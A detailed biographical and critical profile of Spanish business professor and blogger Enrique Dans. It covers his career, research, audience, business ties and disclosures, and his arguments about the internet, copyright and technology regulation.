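# Enrique Dans: from a biology degree in Galicia to professor of innovation at IE Business School

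## How did a biology graduate become a professor of information systems?

Enrique Dans (born in 1965 in A Coruña, in the Spanish region of Galicia) is professor of innovation at IE Business School in Madrid, where he has taught since 1990. Most people discover his work through his blog, which he has written daily since 2003 and which the Galician newspaper El Correo Gallego (2016) counted among the most popular in Spanish. He writes for people without technical training about how new technology affects companies, consumers and society. IE Business School's *Faculty Spotlight* attributes his following to an early grasp of what a personal blog could do and to a "knack for staying current". The school is his employer, but his long run of daily posts is consistent with its view.

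IE Business School is a private school, formerly called Instituto de Empresa, that now belongs to IE University. Dans's field there, information systems, is the study of how organisations adopt and use computing, and with what effect. It lies between computer science and management. A computer scientist might study how to build a sales database, while a researcher in information systems might study why one firm's sales staff use it and another's ignore it, and whether it earns back its cost. People can therefore enter the field without a computing degree, as Dans did. Nearly everything on record about his motives comes from interviews he gave twenty years or more after the events.

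### A computer instead of a car

Dans traces his interest in computing to 1983, when he wanted a car and his father insisted on a computer. Dans told Machado (2015), in *Todos los cambios generan resistencias, pero el progreso se acaba imponiendo*, that his father thought a computer would be useful to have at home. Galento's *Enrique Dans*, a profile in a book of notable Galicians, adds that a lottery prize paid for the computer.

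He gave the fullest account of what came next in a 2011 interview with Marzo, *Cuando una obra se descarga gratuitamente, genera más dinero*. He learned the machine's language and pirated every program he could find, since by his account shops did not yet sell software for home use. At university he wrote his coursework on a word processor and noticed that he got better marks than his classmates simply because his work looked better. One lecturer gave him the top grade in exchange for typing up her doctoral thesis, which he calls a bribe. He said that learning does not feel hard when the effort brings rewards like these.

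Dans studied biology because he liked animals, and graduated from the Universidade de Santiago de Compostela in 1989. The CV on his website, *Enrique Dans*, lists no job as a biologist. The closest he came was deciding to start a marine farming company, when the industry was in fashion in Galicia and attracted public subsidies. To learn how to run a company, he moved to Madrid and took IE's MBA in 1989-90.

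The MBA included a computing class. Dans already knew the material and was bored, so he began helping the teacher during the sessions. His tutor saw that he could explain technology without talking "like a Martian", as Dans put it to Marzo. By this account, his biology degree helped him, because he had never trained as a computer scientist and so had never picked up the jargon. The school offered him a job, and he said he took it only because the salary was so high that he never again thought about setting up his own firm. He also told Machado that he had enjoyed teaching from the first day because the students were so motivated. The salary may explain why he accepted in 1990, but it does not by itself explain why he was still there decades later.

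### Posts and teaching at IE

The school hired a 25-year-old with a biology degree, a new MBA and no doctorate. *Enrique Dans*, his page on IE's faculty website, lists him as assistant professor from 1990 to 1993, associate professor from 1993 to 2000, and full professor since 2000. He remained an associate professor throughout his four years of doctoral study in California. According to the dated list in his CV, he also chaired the school's information systems and technology area from June 2001 to January 2005, though the biographical sketch at the top of the same document says he became chair on his return in 2000. His time as chair partly contradicts his remark to Marzo that he had spent more than two decades at the school "dodging" posts of responsibility, though the CV shows no later management post.

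His title has changed with his interests. In October 2010, the Financial Times profile *Enrique Dans Professor of the Week* called him professor of information technologies and systems, and a newspaper was still using a similar title in May 2015. By June 2016, El Correo Gallego was introducing him as professor of innovation. That September he became the school's senior adviser on innovation and digital transformation, a role he holds alongside the professorship.

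Dans's position at IE does not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. His CV, which includes audience figures from August 2025 and an article due out in 2026, still lists the adviser's role of 2016 as his most recent IE post. He has added affiliations elsewhere. He is a senior fellow in the technology policy programme of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, according to CEPA's *Enrique Dans*, and his CV also lists him as a visiting professor at Oxford and at Spain's Diplomatic School.

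Dans's teaching has changed less than his titles. He brought the internet into his courses in 1993, when few companies had any use for it. In 2011 he was still teaching the core information systems course he had started with, though he said he had more fun with electives such as one on Web 2.0, the name then used for sites whose users supply the content. His CV lists courses on innovation, digital journalism, the social web and the management of technology start-ups. It also gives self-reported student ratings, consistently above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

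### The doctorate at UCLA

Dans had taught for six years before he began a doctorate. He told Machado that IE needed staff with doctorates and offered to finance one at a foreign university. Several universities accepted him, and he chose the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). His CV says that he "got a grant" in 1996 but doesn't name the funder, so the grant may have come from IE. UCLA evidently contributed money too, since the CV lists several UCLA fellowships and awards between 1997 and 1999. He also taught there, as an instructor on a management fellowship programme.

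In a column for the business magazine Capital twenty years after his return, Dans described his California years as his real baptism of fire on the internet. He had previously taught the internet as a subject for managers. At UCLA, which had sent the first message over ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, he learned it "from below", starting with protocols and programming languages. He came home in May 2000 with a PhD in Management, specialising in information systems. His CV also lists undated postdoctoral studies at Harvard Business School.

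Dans told Machado that his thesis was about the press and the internet, but its title, *Three essays on IT innovation and productivity*, mentions neither (IT stands for information technology). The format explains most of the difference. In management and economics, a thesis of "three essays" is a set of separate studies under one heading. Dans's CV names two subjects, the move of newspapers from paper to screen and the measurable effects of IT in small and medium-sized firms. He mentioned only the first when speaking to a newspaper. Presumably "innovation" in the title refers to the work on newspapers and "productivity" to the work on small firms.

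In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and researchers spent the following years testing whether spending on computers paid off. Ndong Ntah (2004), in *Informatisation et performance dans la PME au Cameroun*, pointed out that most of those who studied individual firms looked at large ones and very few at small ones. Dans's paper *IT investment in small and medium enterprises: paradoxically productive?* looked at smaller firms, and its title puns on Solow's paradox. It circulated at UCLA as a working paper in 1999, so it is probably related to one of the essays, although his CV does not match papers to essays.

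### What the research found

The newspaper half of the thesis also closely matches a published paper, *Internet Newspapers* (Dans, 2000), in which Dans examined what allows a newspaper's website to reach a large readership. He used data on 15 Spanish newspapers, covering between 2 and 20 months each, and compared the online figures with the characteristics of the printed editions and general patterns of internet use to isolate the factors that mattered. Reading online differed strongly from reading on paper, above all in the balance between weekdays and weekends. Visitors also opened few pages each time, which Dans took as a sign that they came for something specific and did not browse as they would with a printed paper.

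The weekday result is a direct observation, but the second is an interpretation, since few pages per visit could equally mean that there was little to read or that pages loaded slowly. Dans remembered the early site of El Correo Gallego as a very simple page that summarised the printed edition.

In a companion paper, *Internet Marketing the News*, Pauwels and Dans (2001) studied the same business from the marketing side. They compared 12 Spanish newspapers with one another and over time to see whether an established newspaper could carry its brand strength over to its website, measured in visits and page views. They found that it could. Online readership depended on how popular the printed paper was and how closely its typical reader resembled the typical internet user of the day, so a big newspaper whose readers did not fit that profile could still do poorly online.

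Dans wrote his most prominent academic paper with E. Burton Swanson, who taught information systems at UCLA. It appeared in MIS Quarterly, one of the field's leading journals. Old software is expensive to maintain, and most organisations eventually replace it. *System Life Expectancy and the Maintenance Effort* (Swanson and Dans, 2000) examines how managers decide when a system has reached the end of its life, and whether that expectation affects how much they spend on upkeep.

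They proposed that managers "equilibrate", or balance the maintenance they put into a system against the years they expect it to last. A manager who plans to replace the payroll software in two years, for example, has little reason to pay for improvements now. They tested the idea by fitting a structural equation model to data on 758 systems in 54 organisations. This statistical technique estimates several linked relationships at once, so the same quantity can be an effect of some factors and a cause of others.

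The data supported the model. Systems with greater "familial complexity", which concerns a system's ties to related systems in the organisation's portfolio, took more maintenance. Larger systems had longer expected remaining lives, contrary to earlier research on how managers ought to behave. Swanson and Dans advised organisations to document their portfolios better and assess performance regularly.

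The study is careful and its sample is respectable, but it has clear limits. The authors called the model exploratory. "Remaining life" measured how long managers expected systems to last, not when they were actually switched off, so the paper says only that larger systems "may tend" to live longer.

### Lonxanet, the online fish market

Back in Spain, Dans turned to the Galician seafood trade he had once meant to join. His CV lists him as founder of Lonxanet.com, which sold small-scale fishers' catch online. The name comes from *lonxa*, the Galician word for a local auction market where fishers land and sell their fish.

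Dans and the biologist Juan Freire described the problem in *IT as agent of social change* (2002), a case study for an international information systems conference in Barcelona. Galician seafood sold for very high prices in Spain, but it passed through a long, opaque chain of intermediaries between the auction and the final customer. The fishers took all the risk of going to sea but received a tiny part of the possible profit.

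Lonxanet responded with an electronic marketplace partly owned by the fishers' organisations. It combined marketing with logistics and sold directly to restaurants and other final buyers, which would give the fishers control over the whole supply chain. Dans and Freire also expected that fishers who earned more from each catch would stop thinking only of survival and begin to care whether the fish stock lasted.

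The business operated as a direct sales channel for the *cofradías*, or fishers' guilds, of several Galician districts. How far it changed their lives is harder to establish. A founder wrote the case study of his own company, arguing from the design of the business to its hoped-for effects without comparing fishers' incomes before and after. The conference version analyses Lonxanet's "potential role" as a catalyst of changes, while the version that IE circulated as a working paper, Dans's *IT As Agent Of Social Change*, drops "potential" and calls the changes "drastic". The more cautious wording suits the evidence better. García Allut also put a question mark in the title of a further article on the venture, *La pesca artesanal gallega y el problema de la comercialización* (2003), when asking whether Lonxanet was an alternative.

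### From research journals to prefaces

The Lonxanet paper dates from a short, busy period. According to his own list, Dans published in five English-language research journals and spoke at several academic conferences between 2000 and 2002. The list includes only one later article in such a journal, a 2006 case study of the Spanish bookseller Casa del Libro. The last research grant on his CV came from the consultancy Accenture in 2005.

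He turned mostly to other kinds of writing. In 2006 and 2007 he wrote nine pieces for the computer magazine PC Actual, each two to five pages long, about topics such as spam, online video and the virtual world Second Life. He had already started writing for Harvard Deusto, a Spanish group of management magazines. From 2008 to 2019 he contributed sixteen prefaces and epilogues to other people's books, including a guide to Twitter for cardiologists and the Spanish edition of Julian Assange's *Cypherpunks*. His own three books, all for general readers, came out in 2010, 2019 and 2023. The CV lists everything, including magazine columns, under "Academic publications", so the length of the list is a poor guide to how much research it contains.

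Part of the explanation is chance. Dans recalled that when he came back from UCLA, the school gave him an office next to its communications department, so he was the nearest person to ask whenever a journalist rang with a question about the internet. But he also preferred this role. "I hate ivory towers," he told the Financial Times, which reported that he saw blogging as an important new way to communicate academic ideas.

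The change affects how one should read him. His papers from around 2000 state their data and method, so other researchers can check them. His later work offers arguments and examples, and much of it is about subjects outside his published research, which covered newspapers, software maintenance and the use of IT in firms. The first title on the list to mention artificial intelligence is a 2017 chapter for a UNESCO book. The newest entry, due in 2026 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is about why Europe began to distrust big technology companies before the United States did.

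## Where does he publish, who reads him, and what are his business ties?

When Dans returned to Madrid in May 2000, technology shares were near their peak, and he could get almost anything he said about the internet published. In his anniversary column for Capital, he recalled enjoying explaining things to the reporters that the communications department next door sent him. He thought they liked talking to an academic who wasn't trying to sell them anything. He later acquired shares, board seats and sponsors, which made that claim harder to make.

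He has given two different counts of the articles he wrote in those years. In Capital he said he wrote about two hundred between 2000 and the start of his blog in 2003. In the 2011 interview with Marzo he said more than two thousand, many of them unsigned. May 2000 to February 2003 is roughly a thousand days, so the higher figure would mean two articles a day on top of his teaching, and the lower one about six a month. Two hundred is far more believable, unless he was also counting work from the 1990s.

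By October 2002 the Nasdaq index had lost more than 78% of its value, and Dans recalled a growing number of sceptics who wanted to return to traditional business. He started his own page four months later.

### The blog

A blog is a web page of dated entries, or posts, with the newest at the top and usually space for readers' comments. Dans was an early blogger, though not the first in Spain. *La blogosfera hispana* (Cervera, Estalella et al., 2006), a collection by eighteen Spanish-language bloggers including Dans, dated the first Spanish blogs to a little over five years earlier. In one chapter, Cervera also noted that many new blogs, perhaps most, ended soon after they started.

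Dans published his first blog post on 21 February 2003, at the age of 37. Twelve years later, he told Machado that Google had bought Blogger, a free service for publishing blogs, on the same day. The American journalist Dan Gillmor had in fact broken the news of the purchase six days earlier, on 15 February, so Dans seems to have merged the two events in his memory.

He told Machado that he started the blog to force himself to write every day and so keep up to date, because his students pay for his classes and should get the most for their money. He told Marzo that the blog "put me in order", and described it as a catalogue of interesting news filtered through his opinion of it. In his 2022 anniversary post, Dans described the habit as reading the day's news, choosing one subject and writing about it.

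In *Veintitrés años. Se dice pronto…*, his anniversary post of February 2026, Dans says he has published at least one article every day since the blog began, often two and sometimes three. Over twenty-three years, that would come to at least about 8,400 posts. Every 21 February he leaves technology aside to celebrate the blog's anniversary. These posts drew 30 comments in 2020, 110 in 2024 and 62 in 2026, which gives a rough indication of how many regular readers take part.

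Commenters also do some of an editor's work on the blog. Dans told Marzo that he doesn't worry much about being wrong, since some reader with more experience will always correct him. That correction comes only after publication, and only if someone who knows better reads the post and comments, whereas reviewers at the journals where he had published around 2000 looked for mistakes before anything went into print.

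In 2011, his rule was never to delete a comment for its content, though he might for the way it was expressed. Dans (2026) explained in *Llega el spam de comentarios con inteligencia artificial* that regular commenters can post freely, while everyone else waits for his approval. One morning in September 2026, he found more than fifty comments in the queue. They were written in correct Spanish and responded to the article, and a few were moderately interesting. Akismet, the filter that normally catches spam on his site, had let them all through. He could identify them as spam only by their English-sounding names and links to spam sites.

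Before this, spam had taken up almost none of his time. Now he had to read each comment closely, because if he deleted one too hastily, he could shut out a genuine new reader. He explained how such comments are produced by citing the security company SentinelOne's research on AkiraBot, a program that copied text from a website, used an AI model to write a message tailored to it, and posted the result. AkiraBot had targeted more than 420,000 domains and succeeded on at least 80,000. Dans did not establish that it had attacked his page, but the method fits what he found there. He expects sites to respond by asking for proof of identity, a track record or payment, which would make the web less open.

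A month earlier, some readers were accusing Dans himself of having a chatbot write his articles, and LinkedIn had introduced a button for marking posts as "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-made text. Dans (2026), in *Del detector de inteligencia artificial al linchamiento algorítmico*, replied angrily that he had never used AI to write his articles. He correctly pointed out that an author cannot prove this, so readers have to take his word for it. His best evidence is that he had kept up the same daily pace for nearly twenty years before ChatGPT appeared. He does defend machine translation of a finished article, arguing that the ideas remain the author's, and he illustrates many posts with AI-generated images.

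The whole blog is free to read. In *llms.txt*, a file on his site with notes for AI language models, Dans says anyone may reuse his texts if they credit him. He adds that his positions may have changed over the years, so nobody should treat an old post as his current view without checking recent ones.

### Newspapers, magazines and English editions

Dans has written regularly for the Spanish press for most of this time. According to the biography that CEPA publishes, he has written a weekly column for the business daily Expansión since 2001. His own CV is nearly identical but lists a weekly column in the online newspaper El Español instead, so CEPA's version is probably older. The El Español column appears in Invertia, the paper's business section, under the heading "Después de la pandemia" ("After the pandemic"). In one instalment, *La IA prostituida*, Dans (2025) predicted that brands would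 colonise AI chatbots as they had colonised the web.

He began publishing in English in 2013 on Medium, a platform where anyone can post articles, and many of his Spanish posts have had English versions there since July of that year. From 2014 to 2021 he was a senior contributor to the US edition of Forbes. He does not explain in his CV why he stopped. Since 2025 he has written weekly for the US business magazine Fast Company. The English versions have at least some specialist readers, since Downes, in *Author Record*, lists him among the writers cited in OLDaily, a Canadian newsletter.

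### How many people read him?

Dans publishes his own audience figures. The latest set dates from August 2025.

| Channel | Figure given by Dans | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Blog | more than 10,000 a day | visits |
| Feedly | 54,468 | subscribers through a news-reading service |
| E-mail | 9,017 | subscribers |
| Medium | 71,476 | readers of the English versions |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 253,061 | followers |
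| LinkedIn | 121,964 | followers |
| Facebook | 37,418 | followers |

He also gives two figures for his readers on the magazine app Flipboard, 35,148 and 32,102, so at least one is presumably out of date.

Adding the rows together would overstate his readership, because one person can follow him in several places and a follower may never open an article. Daily visits are probably the best measure here of how many people read him, and they equal about 4% of his following on X. That is still a large daily audience for a professor writing alone.

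His following on X, the largest in the table, has stopped growing. Marzo put it at more than 140,000 in 2011, and IE Business School at more than 266,000 around 2021. By August 2025 it had fallen by about 13,000, or 5%. In his CV, Dans describes himself as the business school professor with the most followers on Twitter in the world, but he cites no ranking.

### What the awards measure

His longest-running honour is a place on the newspaper El Mundo's list of influential Spaniards. According to his CV, he has made the paper's top 25 for technology and the internet each year from 2006 onwards. Machado explained more exactly in 2015 that El Mundo names the 500 most influential Spaniards, and that Dans had been in the internet group of 25 for nine years running. El Mundo also named his blog one of the hundred best in Spanish and English in 2009.

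Thinkers50, a London-based organisation that ranks management thinkers, shortlisted him for its digital thinking award in 2015. He does not list a win. This is the only one of his main honours that concerns the quality of ideas. In 2016 Adigital, the Spanish digital economy association, which represents companies that do business online, gave him its prize for communication and dissemination. The prize shows that the industry valued how he explained it to the public.

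Forbes España listed him among the best business influencers every year from 2019 to 2022. IE Business School highlighted his Twitter following when it reported the honour, which suggests that reach counted for a good deal. He was also writing for the American edition of Forbes during the first three of those years. The awards are decent evidence that people in Spanish media and business pay attention to him, but they don't measure how often he has been right.

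### Shares, boards and gifts

Dans began consulting in 1992, two years after he joined IE. Most of the clients he names hired him before his doctorate for practical jobs, such as designing and training a mobile workforce for Barclays Bank in 1995. Later clients include the olive oil company Deoleo, which he advised on social media strategy in 2014. In 2008 he was an expert witness in the case between the broadcaster Telecinco and Google, though he does not say in his CV which side called him.

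His ties to companies in the fields he writes about matter more for a commentator. He lists himself as a shareholder and adviser of the young internet companies Weblogs SL, Petuky, DoctorDoctor and Spotbros. In 2011 he owned 10% of Weblogs SL, which published blogs on particular themes. He sat on the board of El Español from 2015 to 2020. He also lists a seat on the strategic advisory board of BigML, a machine-learning company, and the role of "Key Opinion Leader" for the Chinese technology company Huawei. This is a marketing term for someone a company cultivates because other people follow their views.

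Of these entries, only the one for El Español has dates. The CV does not show whether Dans still holds the Weblogs shares, when Huawei engaged him or what either side gained. This is a weakness because a tie to a company matters most when he is writing about that company.

Other companies have paid for or published his work. According to CEPA, the bank Banesto and the department store chain El Corte Inglés sponsored the free online edition of his 2010 book. Dans describes that edition in almost the same words in his current CV but leaves out the sponsors. The telecoms company Vodafone published a book he co-wrote in 2015, and in 2016 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller published his analysis of Netflix's arrival in Spain. France Telecom's foundation in Spain published the 2006 collection on blogs, although its editor noted that the contributors were unpaid.

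Dans told Marzo that BlackBerry, then a leading smartphone maker, had given him many handsets. A year earlier, he had told the Financial Times that he wants to feel the effect of a new technology on himself first, and that this sparks his research. Free devices therefore contribute directly to his research, and a manufacturer that supplies them gets its products in front of him before a rival that doesn't.

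He also speaks at events. Penoucos (2015), in *Un futuro sin conectarse a la Red es posible*, interviewed him before he closed a conference on digital skills for the provincial council of Lugo. Speaking fees can be a large source of income for well-known business professors, but Dans lists none in his CV.

### Is disclosure enough?

Dans acknowledged to Marzo that the blog made some money and that he accepted the handsets, but said he always disclosed such things in a note to readers. He argued that if he ever sold a post or took money to say something, people would find out because news spreads so easily online. "My reputation is the only thing I have," he said, adding that people imagined he was rich when he was an ordinary teacher who drove a Ford Focus.

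The argument is strongest for secret payments, because a professor caught selling his opinion would lose much more than the fee, and many people at the paying company could expose him. It is weaker for ordinary favours and investments, which need no secret bargain that could be exposed. Someone who owns part of a company, for example, may sincerely come to think well of it.

In the same interview, Marzo printed a list of Dans's three favourite internet companies: Amazon, the property site Idealista and Weblogs SL. Dans said he had to declare a 10% stake in Weblogs SL. He followed his own rule, and readers could discount the recommendation, but he was still recommending a company he partly owned to an audience that trusted his judgement of the internet.

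In a January 2026 copy of the file for language models, Dans calls himself Director of Innovation at TuringDream, a start-up that applies AI to education. He does not mention there whether he owns shares. Adara Ventures' *Why we invested in TuringDream* (2025) describes a Madrid company that builds applications from several cooperating AI agents, and reports a first large funding round of €6 million, which Adara co-led.

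TuringDream is also connected to his employer, IE University. The university's *Artificial intelligence and education* (2026) advertised an online session on 3 February about "the TuringDream case" for people interested in its master's degrees. The session was to include a demonstration of how the company's system could detect a student's frustration and offer a nudge.

Dans has disclosed his role at TuringDream in a file written for machines, which few people would think to open. He leaves it out of his CV, including the copy on his site in August 2026, although he lists his BigML and Huawei roles there. Readers of his articles on AI in education would need to know about the job, but they would learn of it only if he repeated the disclosure in the article itself.

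## What has he argued about the internet, copyright and business?

In *Todo va a cambiar* ("Everything is going to change"), subtitled "Technology and evolution: adapt or disappear", Dans (2010) warned older companies what would happen if they ignored young internet firms like those he has backed. Vint Cerf, an engineer who helped design the internet's basic protocols, wrote the foreword.

Dans argues that technology changes consumers' habits, so a business model that suited the old habits stops working. A company that sticks to it faces what the publisher's summary calls a "slow but inexorable disappearance". His examples come from music, film, the press and book publishing. He later told Machado that the book's title was a small trick, because everything had already changed.

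Dans, a biology graduate, has continued to use evolutionary comparisons. In *Veinticinco años de web*, Dans (2014) compared managers who fought the web to a dinosaur opposing glaciation. He called politics the most important industry still to convert and said it would resist hardest. His 2023 book has a chapter called "The internet and the Cambrian explosion", after the period more than 500 million years ago when most of the main animal groups appeared in the fossil record.

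In the interview with Machado, he said "You can't fight progress" and likened taxi drivers who opposed Uber to the people who had resisted mechanical looms and the railway. He preferred the approach of a hotel owner who had stopped fighting Airbnb and begun selling extra services to its guests.

### Dinosaurs cannot pass laws

Unlike dinosaurs, which could not affect the climate, taxi drivers can influence change by voting, striking and suing. Five months before Dans gave that interview, a Madrid judge ordered Uber to stop connecting passengers with unlicensed drivers in Spain. Uber returned to Madrid in 2016 with licensed drivers. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union classed the unlicensed service as transport, which left national governments free to regulate it. The app survived, as Dans expected, but it had to follow rules set by courts and legislators.

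The press supports his argument better. In a chapter of *eEspaña 10 años* (2010), a book from Fundación Orange, a telecoms company's foundation, he described newspapers copying the best features of blogs, such as permanent links and readers' comments. He also accused publishers of seeking legal protection against sites that linked to their news. A 2014 Spanish law gave them some protection by making news aggregators pay for excerpts. Google closed its Spanish news service that December rather than pay, and reopened it only in 2022.

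The advice to "adapt or disappear" is only useful to a firm that can choose its strategy, and such a firm can also choose to lobby for a new law. As a prediction, it has no deadline, so anyone can claim that a firm that has refused to adapt will still disappear eventually. Enthusiasm for technology does not guarantee survival either. In his column for Capital, Dans wrote that many companies that had scorned the internet later disappeared, but he also recalled that many technology companies had failed by October 2002.

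In his second book, *Viviendo en el futuro* ("Living in the future", 2019), Dans credits constant competition with rapid innovation and better lives for most people, but also blames it for a climate emergency that could end civilisation. He concludes that society must question growth without limit. Bueno (2020), introducing the book in the business daily elEconomista, noted that Dans no longer seemed very happy with where innovation had led. Dans had presented competition in his first book as the way to decide which firms deserve to last, but he now argues that somebody has to change the rules because the winners can ruin the environment for everyone.

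The 2019 book has nearly 400 pages and some 500 references, according to a review by Berciano Jiménez (2021), *Viviendo en el futuro*. In the book, Dans criticises schools that still teach by memorisation, carmakers that cling to fossil fuels and multinationals that exploit workers. He wrote that most of the changes needed had to happen by 2020, or 2025 at the latest, and that after that "nothing we do will matter". That deadline has passed, and the claim was too strong when he made it. Climate scientists expect the damage to grow with each additional fraction of a degree, so late cuts in emissions still help.

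In his most recent book, *Todo vuelve a cambiar* ("Everything changes again", 2023), Dans argues that Web3 will transform most industries. Web3 is a proposed version of the internet built on blockchains, which are records that many computers share and no single party can secretly alter. It is meant to make intermediaries unnecessary, because strangers who can trust the shared record have less need of a bank or platform to vouch for a payment or contract. The theory leaves open who would help a user who has lost a password or been defrauded, which is part of what banks do. One of the book's twelve chapters is about "the bad guys".

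The book came out in April 2023, five months after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Machine learning, the technology behind ChatGPT, has since spread much faster than Web3, but Dans did not cover it until chapter eleven. Deusto, the publisher, says in its English summary, *Everything Is Changing Once Again* (2023), that ChatGPT wrote part of the introduction. Dans later insisted that he has never used AI to write his articles, but that claim does not extend to his books.

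### Who should earn from a copy?

Dans's view of copyright follows from the 2010 book. He told Marzo that until the file-sharing program Napster appeared in 1999, the value lay in the physical copy. Record companies and publishers made the copies, so they controlled the rights and kept most of the money, while the author got about 10%. This made sense when copies were expensive. He argued that now that anyone can make a copy with a click, an industry that sells copies has lost its purpose, and the law should reward the creator directly.

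He put this more bluntly to Barrientos (2012), in *La innovación cuestiona la estabilidad de todo*. She quoted Alan Solomont, the US ambassador, as saying that innovation depends partly on enforcing intellectual property rights. Dans called this "completely false" and said the ambassador was defending an American export industry.

Dans is right that copies have become almost free, but the first copy of a film can still cost millions, and someone has to recover that money. His answer was better legal services. He said Spaniards downloaded so much because they had no decent alternative such as Netflix and because the industry insulted its customers. He also blamed the industry for Netflix's absence, saying it asked three times the normal price for rights. Netflix reached Spain in 2015, and millions of people there now pay for streaming. But streaming services have to pay for licences, which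 are worth little if anyone may legally copy the films without one.

### The canon digital and the Ley Sinde

Dans fought two measures that protected the older model. The canon digital added a charge to the price of recording devices and blank discs, to compensate rights holders for copies people may lawfully make for themselves. In his chapter for Fundación Orange, he objected that the government had chosen the taxed products arbitrarily and that the charge sometimes exceeded the price of the product. A private body collected it as a monopoly and did not reveal how it shared out the money. He also thought it absurd to charge people for private copies while treating them as criminals for copying. Rights holders could answer that the charge covered only private copying, such as copying a CD for the car, and not sharing it with strangers.

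His complaint that the charge was arbitrary was stronger, and the EU's Court of Justice partly agreed with it in October 2010. In a case between a Spanish shop and SGAE, Spain's main society for collecting authors' royalties, the court ruled that Spain could not apply the charge indiscriminately, including to equipment that businesses bought for purposes other than private copying. The government abolished the charge at the end of 2011 and compensated rights holders from the state budget instead. Courts then rejected that system too, and Spain brought back a revised charge in 2017.

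The fight over the Ley Sinde was louder. *Contra González-Sinde* (2010), a post on a University of Valencia blog, recounts that the cabinet approved a draft law on the "sustainable economy" on 27 November 2009. A provision near the end dealt with copyright. In *Spanish activists issue manifesto on the rights of Internet users*, Doctorow (2009) relayed the activist Javier Candeira's warning that the provision would let the culture ministry take down websites, or have internet providers block foreign ones, without a court order.

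Opponents answered within days with a ten-point manifesto, "In defence of fundamental rights on the internet". Its last point rejected changing fundamental rights through an ordinary law about something else. Error500's *Manifiesto "En defensa de los derechos fundamentales en internet"* listed Dans's blog among the places where readers could follow the dispute. By Dans's own count, the text appeared more than 900,000 times on the web within hours, but that figure counts copies and doesn't show how many people supported it.

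On 3 December the minister, Ángeles González-Sinde, met a group of internet entrepreneurs, journalists and bloggers. Dans wrote that the government had invited some of the people who wrote the manifesto. He was presumably one of them, since *Culture Minister meets with representatives of the Internet sector* (2009), a notice from IFACCA, an international federation of arts councils, lists him as present. Julio Alonso, the founder of Weblogs SL, in which Dans held shares, also attended.

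IFACCA describes the meeting as a constructive first contact at which everyone agreed on the need to develop online content, but Dans wrote that it showed the ministry was unwilling to negotiate.

The government then brought judges into the procedure, but Dans was no happier. He saw the new version as a special court designed for the rights holders, who had kept losing in ordinary courts. He summed up their attitude as "The judges have no idea, let's change judges."

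Parliament passed the provision in February 2011, after a committee of the lower house had voted it down, and it took effect in March 2012. A commission in the culture ministry investigated complaints against websites. The protesters had won a requirement that a judge authorise any blocking, but the judge could only approve or refuse it.

The argument for going through a ministry was speed, since a rights holder who sued could wait years for a ruling. Rights holders also had a broader argument, which appears in brief on the copyright page of Dans's own 2023 book. His publisher, Grupo Planeta, thanks the reader there for buying the book and calls intellectual property "key" to supporting writers and bookshops. The same page carries a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit Dans and share the result on the same terms.

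### Telecinco against YouTube

In February 2008, Telecinco sued YouTube, which Google owns, because users were uploading the broadcaster's programmes. Telecinco wanted YouTube to remove all of them and pay damages. Dans was an expert witness in the case.

The first question was whether YouTube published the videos or only stored them for its users. Spanish law, following an EU directive, protects a company that stores other people's material unless it has "actual knowledge" that something is illegal and fails to act. In *Judgment No. 289/2010* (2010), Commercial Court No. 7 of Madrid treated YouTube as a storage service because users decided what to upload and nobody could check more than 500 million videos in advance. Telecinco therefore had to report each infringing video individually. In February 2007, YouTube had removed the clips the same day Telecinco reported them.

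In a passage that could have come from Dans's book, the judge wrote that the challenge for business was less to protect "vested rights" than to create value in distributing content. He also criticized YouTube, finding "epic declamation" in its appeals to free expression. Google called the ruling a "clear victory for the Internet", according to *YouTube wins piracy case against Spanish TV* (2010). Telecinco (2010) said the judge's reasoning gave a "green light" to its appeal.

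Telecinco lost again in Madrid Provincial Court's *Judgment No. 11/2014* (2014), which held that general warnings and the channel's logo on the screen did not give YouTube actual knowledge of particular infringements. To find every Telecinco clip, YouTube would have had to monitor everything, and EU law forbids courts to impose that duty. However, the judges cancelled the order that Telecinco pay the costs of the first trial, because the legal question was new. Raab (2014), in *Civil Provincial Court of Madrid Clears YouTube of Liability*, noted that the broadcaster could still go to the Supreme Court.

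Both sides had asked to present expert evidence, so it is unclear from the result how much Dans's testimony counted or whether it helped the winner. The result also did not settle the matter for good. In 2019 the EU adopted a copyright directive that makes large video-sharing platforms liable for what users upload unless they obtain licences, or make their best efforts to obtain them and to keep out works that rights holders have identified.

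### Do free downloads earn more?

In 2011 Dans told Marzo that a work people can download freely "in the end generates more money", and said this had been demonstrated. As evidence, he said the list of most downloaded films runs parallel to the list of box-office hits. He explained that someone who wouldn't have gone to the cinema, perhaps for lack of money, downloads the film and talks about it, and some of the people who hear about it buy a ticket.

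The two lists would match even if downloads only reduced sales. Suppose a million people want to see one film and 100,000 want to see another, and one in ten downloads the film instead of paying. The first film sells 900,000 tickets and has 100,000 downloads; the second sells 90,000 and has 10,000. The first film tops both lists even though every download replaced a ticket sale. Popularity raises both figures, so comparing hits with flops cannot show how downloading affects sales.

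The useful comparison is between what people paid for and what they would have paid for without illegal copies. The consultancy Ecorys tried to estimate the difference for the European Commission in a study finished in 2015, which became public in 2017. It surveyed nearly 30,000 people in six European countries, including Spain. For recent hit films, it estimated that every ten illegal viewings displaced about four legal ones.

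Ecorys found no robust evidence that illegal copies of music and books displaced sales, and illegal copies of video games may even have increased them. It warned that failing to detect an effect does not prove there is none. These results partly support Dans against an industry that counted every download as a lost sale, but they go against him on hit films, the example he chose.

His other evidence was his book *Todo va a cambiar*. He had negotiated with the publisher over the rights before signing the contract, and people put the book on file-sharing networks as soon as it came out. He told Marzo that the resulting word of mouth made it outsell every other title in the publisher's management list. The sharing may have helped, but Dans also had a famous blog and a foreword by Vint Cerf, and nobody knows how many copies a locked version would have sold. He also had a professor's salary, so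 he risked less by giving up some sales in exchange for readers than a novelist who lives on royalties would.

### From the agora to the monster

Dans was just as hopeful about social networks at first. In 2010 he called the world of blogs a true agora, the public square of a Greek city, and in 2011 he told Marzo that the internet was leading to "a more qualified democracy". He also described the networks as an almost perfect way for companies to reach customers. A year later he told Barrientos that an executive who stayed off them was failing the company.

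In 2015 Machado asked him whether it was good for children to be on social networks. He answered that it was bad for them not to be, because their absence would be a sign of isolation and exclusion. But he wanted rules at home, which he compared to the limits his own generation had faced on playing ball all day.

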